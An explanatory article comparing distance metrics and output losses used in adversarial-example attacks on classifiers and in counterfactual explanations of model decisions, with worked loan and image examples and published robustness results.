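# Choosing a distance metric for adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

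## The optimisation problem both fields solve

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a completed form, into an output, such as a label or a decision. An adversarial example is an input close to a given one that the model gets wrong. Security researchers study adversarial examples because an attacker can exploit the errors. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have changed the model's output. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make model decisions understandable, offer these explanations to people affected by the decisions. Both groups start from one input and look nearby for another that receives a different output, so what they find depends on how they define "nearby".

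*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2021) uses two cases. In one, a woman applies for a loan through a bank's online portal, entering her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets, and the bank's model rejects her. A counterfactual explanation might be that she would have received the loan if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer open loan. An adversarial example would be the same application with two more pets than she owns. People with pets repaid more often in the bank's past data, so the model counts pets in an applicant's favour and approves the false application, even though her finances are the same.

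In the other case, a postal service uses a model to read handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, and pays the sender €5 whenever a letter goes to the wrong address. An attacker who scatters a few dots around a 0 can make the model output 5. The true label, meaning the answer people judge correct, is still 0. An engineer at the postal service might instead search for a counterfactual to a 6 and find that the model switches to 5 when the lower-left stroke disappears, which is a sensible feature for the model to use.

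### One objective, three ways to pose it

Freiesleben writes the problem behind both searches as

argmin over x′ in X of d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_des)

The expression picks out the x′ for which the sum is smallest. Its parts are these:

- x is the original input, written as a list of numbers: five entries for the loan applicant, 784 pixel brightnesses for the digit.
- x′ is a candidate for the changed input, and X is the set of all inputs on which the model is defined, including many that no applicant and no pen would ever produce.
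- f is the model, and f(x′) is its output for the candidate.
- y_des is the desired output: approval for the applicant, or a 5 for the attacker at the post office.
- d is the input distance, and d′ is the output distance, which measures how far f(x′) still lies from y_des.
- λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how much input distance the search will accept in exchange for a better output.

An invented example shows what λ does. Suppose the bank's model uses salary alone. It gives the applicant a score of 0.3, adds 0.04 for every extra €1,000, and approves at 0.5, so the smallest rise that gets the loan approved is €5,000. Let d be the rise in thousands of euros and d′ the squared gap between her score and 1. With λ at 10, the sum is smallest when her salary doesn't rise. With λ at 20, the minimum is at a rise of €1,875, and the bank still refuses. At 25 it is at exactly €5,000, and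 at 50 it is at €11,250, more than twice what she needs. The sum has a minimum for every λ, but only λ = 25 gives the smallest rise that gets the loan approved.

The problem can also be written without λ, as minimising d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y_des. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started from this version in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They wanted the image nearest to a given one that a network would assign to a chosen class, but they found the exact computation hard and used a penalty instead. Carlini and Wagner (2016) give both versions in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. In the penalty version, a weight c multiplies the input distance instead of the output term, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1/c. A line search tries values of c systematically to find the one that yields the closest image with the target label.

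If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where a search can get stuck), the penalty version would give the exact answer. Szegedy and colleagues point out that neural networks are not convex in general, so their method returns an approximation. A published "smallest change" for a network is therefore usually an upper limit, because the search may have missed a closer input with the same output.

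An attacker may not need the closest input, so the other constrained version fixes a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and accepts any x′ with d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Freiesleben bases his definitions on this contrast. A counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different output, and one exists as long as the model gives a different output anywhere. An adversarial example only has to lie within ε of the original, but the model's output for it has to be wrong. If ε is too small, there may be no adversarial examples, and if it is very large, even an image quite unlike the original will qualify. Some extra distance can help the attacker, because inputs well past the decision boundary, where the model's output switches, tend to fool other models too.

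A counterfactual explanation can mislead if it isn't the closest one. Suppose the closest approved application differs from the applicant's only in salary, and a slightly more distant one differs in both salary and gender. The more distant one would suggest to her that gender played a part, when the model approves her at the higher salary either way. The choice of desired output, y_des, also matters. If she wants premium terms and not just approval, the closest application that earns them may be much further from her own than the closest one that earns the loan.

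One intermediate version, in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024), uses two distance functions and two tolerances, and yields a set of counterfactuals instead of a single one. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, derived upper bounds on the distance between their answers, and checked the bounds on several real data sets.

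### Norms, metrics and the Lp family

None of these versions specifies d. Freiesleben requires only that it be a semi-metric, which means that it is never negative, is zero only when its two inputs are identical, and is the same in both directions. A metric also satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point never makes the total distance shorter. Squared straight-line distance, which Carlini and Wagner use in their statement of the problem, is a semi-metric but not a metric. On a number line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

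Even a semi-metric can be too strict for some purposes, because it must be symmetric. According to *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), the input distance captures the effort a person needs to get from one point to the other. That effort is rarely the same in both directions. For example, paying off a loan is harder than taking one out.

A norm measures the size of a single vector, here the change v = x′ − x. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and it obeys its own triangle inequality. Every norm gives a metric, namely the size of the difference between two inputs. Nearly all the distances in both fields descend from one family, the Lp norms:

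‖v‖p = (|v₁|^p + |v₂|^p + … + |vₙ|^p)^(1/p)

For the change v = (3, 0, −4, 0) to an input with four features, the formula with p = 1 adds the absolute changes and gives 7. With p = 2 it gives the straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5. As p grows, the result approaches the largest absolute change, 4, which is the L-infinity norm. At p = 0 the exponent 1/p is undefined, so by convention L0 is the number of entries that changed, here 2. L0 is not a norm, because doubling v does not double the count, but the number of entries in which two inputs differ is still a metric.

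The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes what the three usual distance metrics measure in an image. L0 is the number of altered pixels. L2 stays small when many pixels change slightly and grows when a few change a lot. L-infinity limits the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels changed. An attacker with an L0 budget therefore produces something like the dots around the 0, while one with an L-infinity budget spreads a faint pattern over the whole image.

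### What closeness is meant to stand for

The people running the search want a small norm only because it stands in for another property, which differs between the two fields.

Attackers usually want imperceptibility, meaning that a person looking at the digit should not notice the change. Explanation writers often want sparsity, a change to only a few features, because a short explanation is easier for people with limited time to take in. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma et al., 2020), a review of 39 papers, found no agreed limit on the number of features, although one of the papers set it at two. Plausibility means that the changed input could occur in the real population, so that the applicant's advice is not based on a person who could not exist. Actionability means that she could make the change herself. She cannot directly change her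 credit score, for example, but she can change it through things such as her income and debts. Some explanations also serve to contest a decision by exposing an error or an unfair ground for it.

In the loan case, actionability can conflict with the power to contest a decision. Suppose the applicant would have been approved with either the higher salary and one loan fewer, or an age five years lower. She can work towards the higher salary and the repayment, but they give her no reason to complain, whereas the counterfactual about her age might be the basis of a discrimination complaint even though she can't act on it. If the bank excludes age from the search so that it gives only advice people can follow, it also removes the explanation that would have been most useful to her in a dispute. Similarly, telling an applicant that two more pets would have won approval is poor advice, but that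 counterfactual is very useful to the bank's engineers because it reveals a fault in the model.

Few existing methods serve all these aims. Verma and colleagues' review compares 29 methods in a table. By a count of the table's columns, 18 encourage sparsity in some way, 11 keep the result near real data, and 10 account for which features a person can act on. Only one, a multi-objective method by Susanne Dandl and colleagues, does all three.

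The choice of norm does not show whether a method aims for sparsity or imperceptibility. Freiesleben lists work that uses L0 and L1 to obtain sparse counterfactuals and work that uses the same norms to obtain imperceptible attacks. An attack that alters a single pixel is as sparse as possible and may also go unnoticed.

### Where the first distances came from

Attacks on learned models are older than the term "adversarial example". Serban and colleagues trace them to 2004, when researchers fooled spam filters by editing e-mails, but did not yet look for the smallest edit that would work. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term and the goal of minimising the edit, which they measured by L2 distance. They reasoned that a tiny change to an image does not normally alter what the image shows, so the true label stays the same and any new output must be a mistake.

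They reported that for every network and every sample they studied, they could find a misclassified image very close to the original. On handwritten digits, with brightness running from 0 to 1, changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. The direction of a change evidently affected the classification far more than its length did. The noise impaired the digits much more for people than the adversarial changes did, and it was also larger in L2, so on that comparison at least L2 matched human perception. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues followed in 2014 with an attack that Freiesleben lists among those using L-infinity.

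Counterfactual explanations come from philosophy. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that "if S had been the case, Q would have been the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. Lewis admitted that the weak spot of his theory was that it underspecified the similarity between worlds. In 2017 Sandra Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning, partly with the "right to explanation" in European data protection law in mind. They inherited the problem of defining similarity, since a computer can only use similarity expressed as a number. They used an L1 norm that weights each feature by how much it varies in the data. They also called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", a description that Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept and Freiesleben rejects.

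### How open the question is

Freiesleben writes that both fields consider the choice of distance for a given use an open problem. He cites one survey from each field, but one supports his claim better than the other.

Serban and colleagues write that choosing an adequate metric "is still an open question". They would still keep the Lp norms for experiments, provided researchers pair them with a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. As of 2020 nobody had solved robustness even under those norms, and they found it hard to believe that a different metric would by itself produce more robust models.

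Verma and colleagues address the choice of a distance less directly. Three of the fifteen research challenges at the end of their review concern parts of the problem, but none covers it in general. First, they consider it "not obvious" how to measure the distance between categories, such as two types of employment. Second, they say methods should reflect that some applicants can change a given feature more easily than others. Third, they call for user studies, because numerical proxies for ease of action may miss how people think. None of the papers they reviewed included one. Freiesleben inferred the general statement from these challenges.

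*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers now broadly agree on what a counterfactual should be like but still disagree on how to formalise it. They often fall back on generic distances while acknowledging their limits. The usual candidates are Manhattan distance (L1), Euclidean distance (L2) and Gower distance, which averages scaled differences in numerical features and mismatches in categorical ones. The paper also warns that results can be highly misleading if researchers generate counterfactuals with a flawed distance and then evaluate them with the same distance. For example, a method that minimises L1 will score well on an L1 test whether or not L1 matches what a loan applicant would consider a small change.

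## How the norm and the units decide the result

The effect of the norm is easiest to see in a model with a linear score, because there a short calculation gives the nearest input with a different output. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose a bank gives each application x the score w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The bank approves every applicant whose score is at least zero. A rejected applicant falls short by m = |w·x + b|. Changing her application by v adds w·v to her score, so she needs the smallest v for which w·v = m.

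### The smallest change under each norm

Hölder's inequality, a standard result in mathematics, limits how much a change of a given size can add to the score:

w·v ≤ ‖v‖p · ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Mathematicians call the Lq norm the dual of the Lp norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are the duals of each other. Since w·v has to equal m, the change cannot be smaller than m divided by the dual norm of the weights. For every p some change reaches that limit exactly, so

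smallest ‖v‖p = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q

The norm also determines which features change, and for an applicant that matters more than the number.

| Norm | Size of the smallest change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | m divided by the largest weight | One feature, the one with the largest weight |
| L2 | m divided by the straight-line length of w | Every feature, in proportion to its weight |
| L-infinity | m divided by the sum of the weights | Every feature, by the same amount |

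(The weights count without their signs, and features with zero weight can stay as they are.)

Under L1, a unit of change adds the same distance in any feature, so the shortest route to a given score puts all the change in the feature that raises the score most per unit. Under L-infinity, the distance is the largest single change, so once one feature has moved by some amount, the others can move just as far without adding distance. Under L2, each feature adds the square of its change to the squared distance, so the first small step in a feature adds little and later steps add more. The shortest route therefore spreads the change until a further gain in score would add the same distance in every feature, which happens when the changes are proportional to the weights.

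For other values of p above 1, each feature changes in proportion to its weight raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 1.5 the power is 2, so a feature with twice the weight changes four times as much. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit, and the feature with the largest weight accounts for almost all of the change.

In *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, Shi and Ding (2019) test whether an input has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε by moving it ε along the weight vector in each direction. If neither move changes the class, no other change of that length will.

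Over short distances, many neural networks behave almost as if their scores were linear. The gradient, which lists how fast the model's loss changes with each entry of the input, then takes the place of w. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) give the best single attack step for each norm. The step changes one pixel under L1, follows the gradient itself under L2, and uses only the signs of the gradient under L-infinity. Changing one pixel per step is slow, so their L1 attack changes a chosen fraction of the most influential pixels at once. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the dual norm of the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary, and one of their attacks starts from that estimate.

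### One loan application in two units

Suppose the applicant's score is 1 short of approval. It rises by 0.2 for every extra €1,000 of salary and by 1 for every loan she closes. If the bank records salary in thousands of euros, the weights are 0.2 and 1 in size. If it records salary in units of €10,000, the weight on salary becomes 2, and the model treats every applicant exactly as before. The smallest changes are these:

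| Norm | Salary in units of €1,000 | Salary in units of €10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Close one loan | Earn €5,000 more |
| L2 | Earn €190 more and close 0.96 loans | Earn €4,000 more and close 0.2 loans |
| L-infinity | Earn €830 more and close 0.83 loans | Earn €3,300 more and close 0.33 loans |

With L1, changing the unit of money can switch the bank's advice from one feature to the other. The switch happens at a unit of €5,000, where the two weights are equal and changing either feature gives the same L1 distance. With L2 and L-infinity, the advice shifts more gradually, but nobody could follow it, since a customer can't close 0.96 of a loan.

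If the search allows only whole loans, the applicant can close one loan or earn €5,000 more. Each option changes a single feature, so its size is the same under L1, L2 and L-infinity. Closing the loan has size 1. The raise has size 5 if income is measured in thousands of euros and 0.5 if it is measured in tens of thousands. Closing the loan is therefore the smaller change in the first unit and the raise is smaller in the second, so the advice here depends on the unit and not on which of the three norms is used. L0 doesn't depend on units because it only counts changed features, but it gives both options the same size, and it counts a raise of €50,000 the same as one of €5,000.

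### Taking the units from the data

The usual repair is to divide each feature by a measure of how much it varies among applicants. Standardising divides by the standard deviation. Wachter and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), divide by the median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

A feature's MAD is the median distance of the values in a reference group from that group's median. Dividing a salary difference by the salary MAD cancels the unit, because both are in euros. If the MADs are €8,000 for salary and 1 for open loans, the €5,000 raise has a distance of 5,000/8,000 = 0.625 and closing a loan has a distance of 1. The raise is the closer counterfactual, whichever unit the bank uses for salary.

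The answer now depends on the reference group. Suppose the bank compares her only with people in her own profession, whose salaries have a MAD of €4,000. The raise is then a distance of 1.25 and closing a loan is still a distance of 1, so the advice switches from the raise to closing a loan, although her finances and the model are the same. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) uses the training data as the reference group and notes that anyone who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs does not have those data and so cannot compute the weights. That would include most applicants who want to check the bank's explanation.

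*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) uses the MAD-weighted distance for loan decisions because it is robust to outliers and gives sparse changes. An invented reference group of five people shows how much robustness to outliers can matter. They earn €26,000, €28,000, €32,000, €36,000 and €38,000, and each has a different number of open loans, from zero to four. In a second version of the group, the best-paid person earns €138,000 instead.

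| Divide by | Cost of the raise, top salary €38,000 | Cost of the raise, top salary €138,000 | Cost of closing a loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Adding one rich person to the data changes the advice from closing a loan to asking for a raise if the features are scaled by their standard deviation or range. The advice doesn't change if they are scaled by their median absolute deviation (MAD).

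The second advantage, sparsity, comes from the L1 norm, which keeps the number of changed features low. The MAD only helps decide which features change. According to *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), using a weighted L1 norm also makes finding the closest counterfactual for a linear model a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly.

The MAD fails on features with little variety. If more than half of the reference group have no pets, the MAD for pets is zero, and the formula divides by zero. For a yes-or-no feature, this happens unless the group splits exactly in half. The standard deviation is zero only if everyone has the same value. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) treats it as a sensible alternative to the MAD for one of the model types it covers. Wachter and colleagues called their distance a "sensible first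 choice" and expected others to refine it for the subject and the task.

### Correlated features and categories

Dividing each feature by its own spread ignores any connection between them. Mahalanobis distance takes the connections into account through the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together:

d(x, x′) = √(vᵀ C⁻¹ v), where v = x′ − x

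In *FOCUS*, Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2019) describe Mahalanobis distance as minimising the size of each change while accounting for correlation. They add that it equals Euclidean distance when the features are uncorrelated, which is true if every feature also has a variance of 1.

If salaries have a standard deviation of €8,000, open loans have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the smallest change under Mahalanobis distance is a raise of about €3,600 and 0.28 fewer loans. If applicants with higher salaries also tend to have more loans, with a correlation of 0.7, the smallest change becomes a raise of about €5,450 and 0.09 *more* loans. Extra borrowing lowers her score, but a change that follows the correlation in the data counts as shorter, and here the reduction in distance outweighs the loss in score. Mahalanobis distance favours typical combinations of features,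 which is one reason DACE pairs it with an outlier test, but it doesn't measure whether the bank wants to advise people to borrow.

Categories need their own rule because a temporary contract can't be subtracted from a permanent one. A common solution is to give each category its own entry, which is 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. A change of contract then alters two entries, so it has size 2 under L1, √2 under L2 and 1 under L-infinity. Gower distance counts any mismatch between categories as 1 and divides each numerical difference by the feature's range. In the group whose salaries run from €26,000 to €38,000, a change of contract would therefore count as much as a €12,000 raise. This equivalence follows from the formula and the lowest and highest salaries in the data, and nothing about contracts or salaries justifies it. If all the features are categories, a distance can simply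 count mismatches, which is called Hamming distance. *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* describes a case in which its weighted distance reduces to Hamming distance.

Lucic and colleagues avoided the problem by removing categorical features from their data and scaling the others to run from 0 to 1. In their view, "minimal" has no single definition, so they let the user choose the distance. Their results show that this choice can also determine which search method looks best. They compared FOCUS with an older method, Feature Tweaking, on several models, including a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that predicts wine quality. For the random forest, Feature Tweaking found closer counterfactuals on average by Euclidean distance (0.174 against 0.188) and Manhattan distance (0.223 against 0.312). FOCUS found closer ones by cosine distance (0.008 against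 0.017), which measures the angle between two inputs.

### Budgets for images

Units cause less trouble with images, because every entry is a brightness on the same scale. Switching from a scale of 0 to 1 to a scale of 0 to 255 multiplies every Lp distance except L0 by 255, and the nearest adversarial example stays the same. But Shi and Ding point out that the typical L2 length of random noise grows with the square root of the number of entries, so an L2 budget has to grow at the same rate to allow the same change per pixel. Scionis and colleagues give the usual L2 budgets as 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 3.0 for ImageNet, a set of larger ones. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, the two budgets allow nearly the same root-mean-square change per entry, about 0.009 for CIFAR-10 and 0.008 for ImageNet.

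Budgets in different norms are harder to compare. At the same radius, the permitted changes nest: every change with an L1 size of at most 1 also has an L2 size of at most 1, and every change with an L2 size of at most 1 has an L-infinity size of at most 1. Researchers use very different radii for each norm, however. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 entries, so the largest changes that each budget allows are as follows:

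| Budget | Largest L1 size | Largest L2 size | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 of 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 27.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity of 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

Each budget allows changes that both of the others forbid. An attacker with the L-infinity budget can shift every colour value by 8/255, for a total L2 change of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget can change a single colour value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A model that is robust to every change within one budget may therefore still fail on changes that only another budget allows.

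### Norms between L1 and L2

Researchers seldom try values of p other than 0, 1, 2 and infinity. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on nine image classifiers and four datasets. To make the attacks comparable, they set the budget for each model, dataset and value of p so that accuracy always fell to a third of its normal level. They then measured how smooth and how sparse the changes were, judging sparsity by how much the change was concentrated in a few pixels rather than by the number of pixels altered.

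Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, but it peaked around 1.3, whereas the linear calculation puts the peak at 1. The best compromise lay between 1.3 and 1.5 in most cases. It was around 1.3 for convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image with small filters, and usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, which varied more. The authors conclude that the standard choices of 1 and 2 are usually worse than a value in between. They measured sparsity and smoothness numerically and did not test whether those measures match what viewers notice.

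The odd result at p = 1 is partly due to the software, because Duhme and colleagues had to use one attack algorithm at exactly p = 1 and another above it. For most models, the second algorithm at p = 1.01 altered fewer pixels than the first did at p = 1, although the two norms are almost identical. The limits on brightness may also contribute. Once the most influential pixel is fully black or white, an attack has to make the rest of its allowed change in other pixels, even under L1. For attacks on image classifiers, at least, the optimiser clearly matters as well as the distance, although the survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) claims that the choice of distance affects the search for counterfactuals and the choice of optimiser does not.

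### Whether robustness carries over

The dual-norm formula gives a reason to expect robustness under one norm to conflict with robustness under another. For example, two linear classifiers for CIFAR-10 images could each have weights of L2 length 1 and give the same image a score 1 away from the decision boundary. If the first classifier puts all its weight on one entry, the smallest change that flips its decision has size 1 under L1, L2 and L-infinity. If the second spreads its weight evenly over all 3,072 entries, the smallest change has size 1 under L2, 55 under L1 and 0.018 under L-infinity. At the usual budgets, the first resists an L-infinity attack but not an L1 attack, and the second does the opposite.

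Tramèr and Boneh proved that, on a simple artificial task, no classifier can be robust to both L1 and L-infinity attacks. One feature usually equals the label, and many others are each weakly correlated with it. An attacker with a small L1 budget can reverse the strong feature, and one with a tiny L-infinity budget can shift all the weak ones at once. For the budgets in their theorem, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The result extends to other pairs of dual norms.

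They then tested real networks built with adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns and teach it to classify the altered images correctly. The percentages below are the shares of MNIST handwritten digits each model still classified correctly under attack.

| Attacks used in training | L-infinity attack, budget 0.3 | L1 attack, budget 10 | L2 attack, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
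| None | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| The strongest of the three for each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

Robustness carried over fairly well between L1 and L2, but hardly at all between either of them and L-infinity. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the first layer of the network trained on L-infinity attacks, which had learned thresholds that set any brightness below the attacker's limit to zero. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and an L-infinity attack cannot brighten them enough to cross the threshold, though an L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels well past it. The thresholds also make the gradient zero, so gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks failed and the model looked more robust than it was.

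On CIFAR-10 the conflict was milder. The model trained on L1 attacks kept 66.2% accuracy against L1 and 53.4% against L-infinity, while the one trained on L-infinity attacks kept 71.0% against L-infinity and only 16.4% against L1. A model trained on the stronger of the two attacks for each image kept 61.1% against an attacker who could choose either, about five points below the best the separate results would allow. Natural images therefore need not produce the total conflict that the theorem shows is possible. An attacker can also mix types of change. When Tramèr and Boneh combined L-infinity noise with small rotations and shifts, accuracy fell to 56.0%, from 65.7% against an attacker limited to one or the other.

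These comparisons use a single budget for each norm, and a different pair of budgets could make either attack look stronger. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, addressed this with 32 attacks of five types, each over a range of budgets, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They chose the ranges by effect. At the bottom of the range, training against the attack should cost almost no ordinary accuracy, and at the top the attack should do serious damage or confuse people. To show why this matters, they also picked deliberately lopsided ranges, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they were. (An elastic attack bends the image slightly instead of altering its brightness.)

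Two of the findings held across whole ranges of budgets. Training against strong elastic attacks improved accuracy against similar attacks and reduced it against every other type. Compared with training against L-infinity attacks, training against L2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy against L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy against every other type. The second finding is some evidence that L2 is the better default for training, although it comes from one network design.

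### Rankings that change with the budget and the norm

Public rankings of robust models usually report accuracy at one budget. Scionis and colleagues argue that this can mislead. They tested 20 published models for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet over a range of budgets. In the rankings, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the L2 budget varied, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places as the L-infinity budget varied. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of about 70% and another about 59%, but the second is more accurate at larger budgets.

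The perturbation budget can determine which of two models looks more robust. In a hypothetical model A, every image has its nearest adversarial example at a distance of 0.6. In model B, that distance is 0.3 for half the images and 1.2 for the other half. At a budget of 0.5, A classifies every image correctly under attack and B classifies half of them correctly. Raising the budget to 1 reduces A's accuracy to zero, while B's stays at half.

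Scionis and colleagues propose plotting accuracy against the budget and comparing the areas under the curves. They divide each model's area by that of an ideal model that combines the best result for every image, and rank the models by this ratio. Nobody has to pick a single budget, but using the whole area is still a choice about which budgets count. The area equals the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, counting misclassified images as zero, so model B wins by 0.75 to 0.6. An operator who expects only attacks of up to 0.5 would be wrong to prefer it. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. The distances Scionis and colleagues measure are upper limits on the true minimum distances, as is usual with neural networks.

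The method still needs a separate ranking for each norm, and on CIFAR-10 the rankings differ widely. The best model under L-infinity, which was trained on L-infinity attacks, came 13th under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. At the usual budgets it classified 67% of images correctly against L-infinity attacks and 8% against L1 attacks. The best model under L0 came 18th under each of the other three norms. Even a model trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together came second under L0 and third under L1 but 15th under L-infinity. On ImageNet the rankings agree much better, and three models from the same research group placed in the top four under every norm. However, all ten ImageNet models were trained on L-infinity attacks, so the rankings may agree only because the models share the same strengths and weaknesses.

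## How distance to the desired output is measured

Researchers usually borrow the output distance, d′(f(x′), y_des), from the loss functions they use to train models. Four are common:

- Squared error is the square of the gap between the model's score and a target score.
- Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired class.
- Hinge loss is the amount by which a score falls short of a threshold. It is zero for every score above the threshold.
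- The margin between class scores extends hinge loss to models with many classes. It is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the desired class, and researchers usually cut it off at zero.

All four measures decrease as a candidate approaches the decision boundary. They differ in what they reward after the decision has flipped, which affects how large a change the search returns.

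### One feature under different losses

Suppose an applicant's score is −1 + δ, where δ is the change to her only feature, and the bank approves her at a score of 0 or above. The smallest change that gets her approved is δ = 1. If the input distance is δ², the search minimises δ² + λ · loss, and the results are as follows:

- Squared error with a target of 0 gives δ = λ/(1 + λ).
- Squared error with a target of 1 gives δ = 2λ/(1 + λ).
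- Hinge loss with its threshold at 0 gives δ = λ/2 until δ reaches 1, and δ = 1 from then on.
- Cross-entropy, with the probability of approval set to 1/(1 + e^(−score)), gives the δ that solves 2δ(1 + e^(δ−1)) = λ.

| λ | Squared error, target 0 | Squared error, target 1 | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
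| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.00 | 3.57 |

With squared error and a target of 0, the search always stops short of getting the applicant approved, because close to the boundary a further step hardly reduces the error but still adds input distance. With a target of 1, the search reaches the boundary at λ = 1 and overshoots it at larger λ, approaching twice the necessary change. Hinge loss falls at a constant rate up to the boundary and stays constant beyond it. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the score rises, so δ grows without limit as λ increases, though slowly.

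The first column matters in practice because Wachter's method uses squared error, and Pawelczyk and colleagues set its target score at 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If a program stops at δ = 0.99 because the score is close enough to the target, the bank still says no. The program needs a slightly higher target or a separate check of the decision.

### Searching for λ

The right λ depends on the model, the input and the loss, so nobody knows it in advance. Wachter's method raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Carlini and Wagner's attack, proposed in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, multiplies the output loss by a constant c, which does the same job as λ.

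*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes a common way to search for c. It starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by ten until an attack succeeds. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded, for nine attempts in all. With cross-entropy, the applicant above would get the values 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 5.5, 3.25, 4.375 and 3.8125. The smallest successful value is 4.375, which gives δ = 1.06, whereas a fixed λ of 10 gives 1.68. The search removes most of the overshoot but requires running the attack nine times. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c when speed matters. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff, Lindberg and Schkoda, 2025) still starts at 0.001 and lets c go as high as 10 billion.

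Carlini and Wagner found that on handwritten digits their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but it made larger changes. The smallest successful c gave a change within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. Their loss was a margin cut off at zero. This loss never overshoots in the one-feature example, so the larger changes must come from the search. When c is large, the first steps follow the loss and almost ignore the input distance, and the search can settle on a worse answer.

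### Seven losses compared

In 2016, when cross-entropy was the usual choice, Carlini and Wagner compared seven output losses. Some used logits, the raw scores a network gives each class. Others used the probabilities that the network calculates from the logits with a function called softmax. For each loss they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 search steps per value. These are the results for digits with a randomly chosen target class, using the method they adopted for keeping pixels in range:

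| Output loss | Attacks that succeeded | Average L2 change in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed margin between logits | 100% | 3.53 |
| Logarithm of a rescaled target probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Shortfall of the target probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Smoothed margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| Margin between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |

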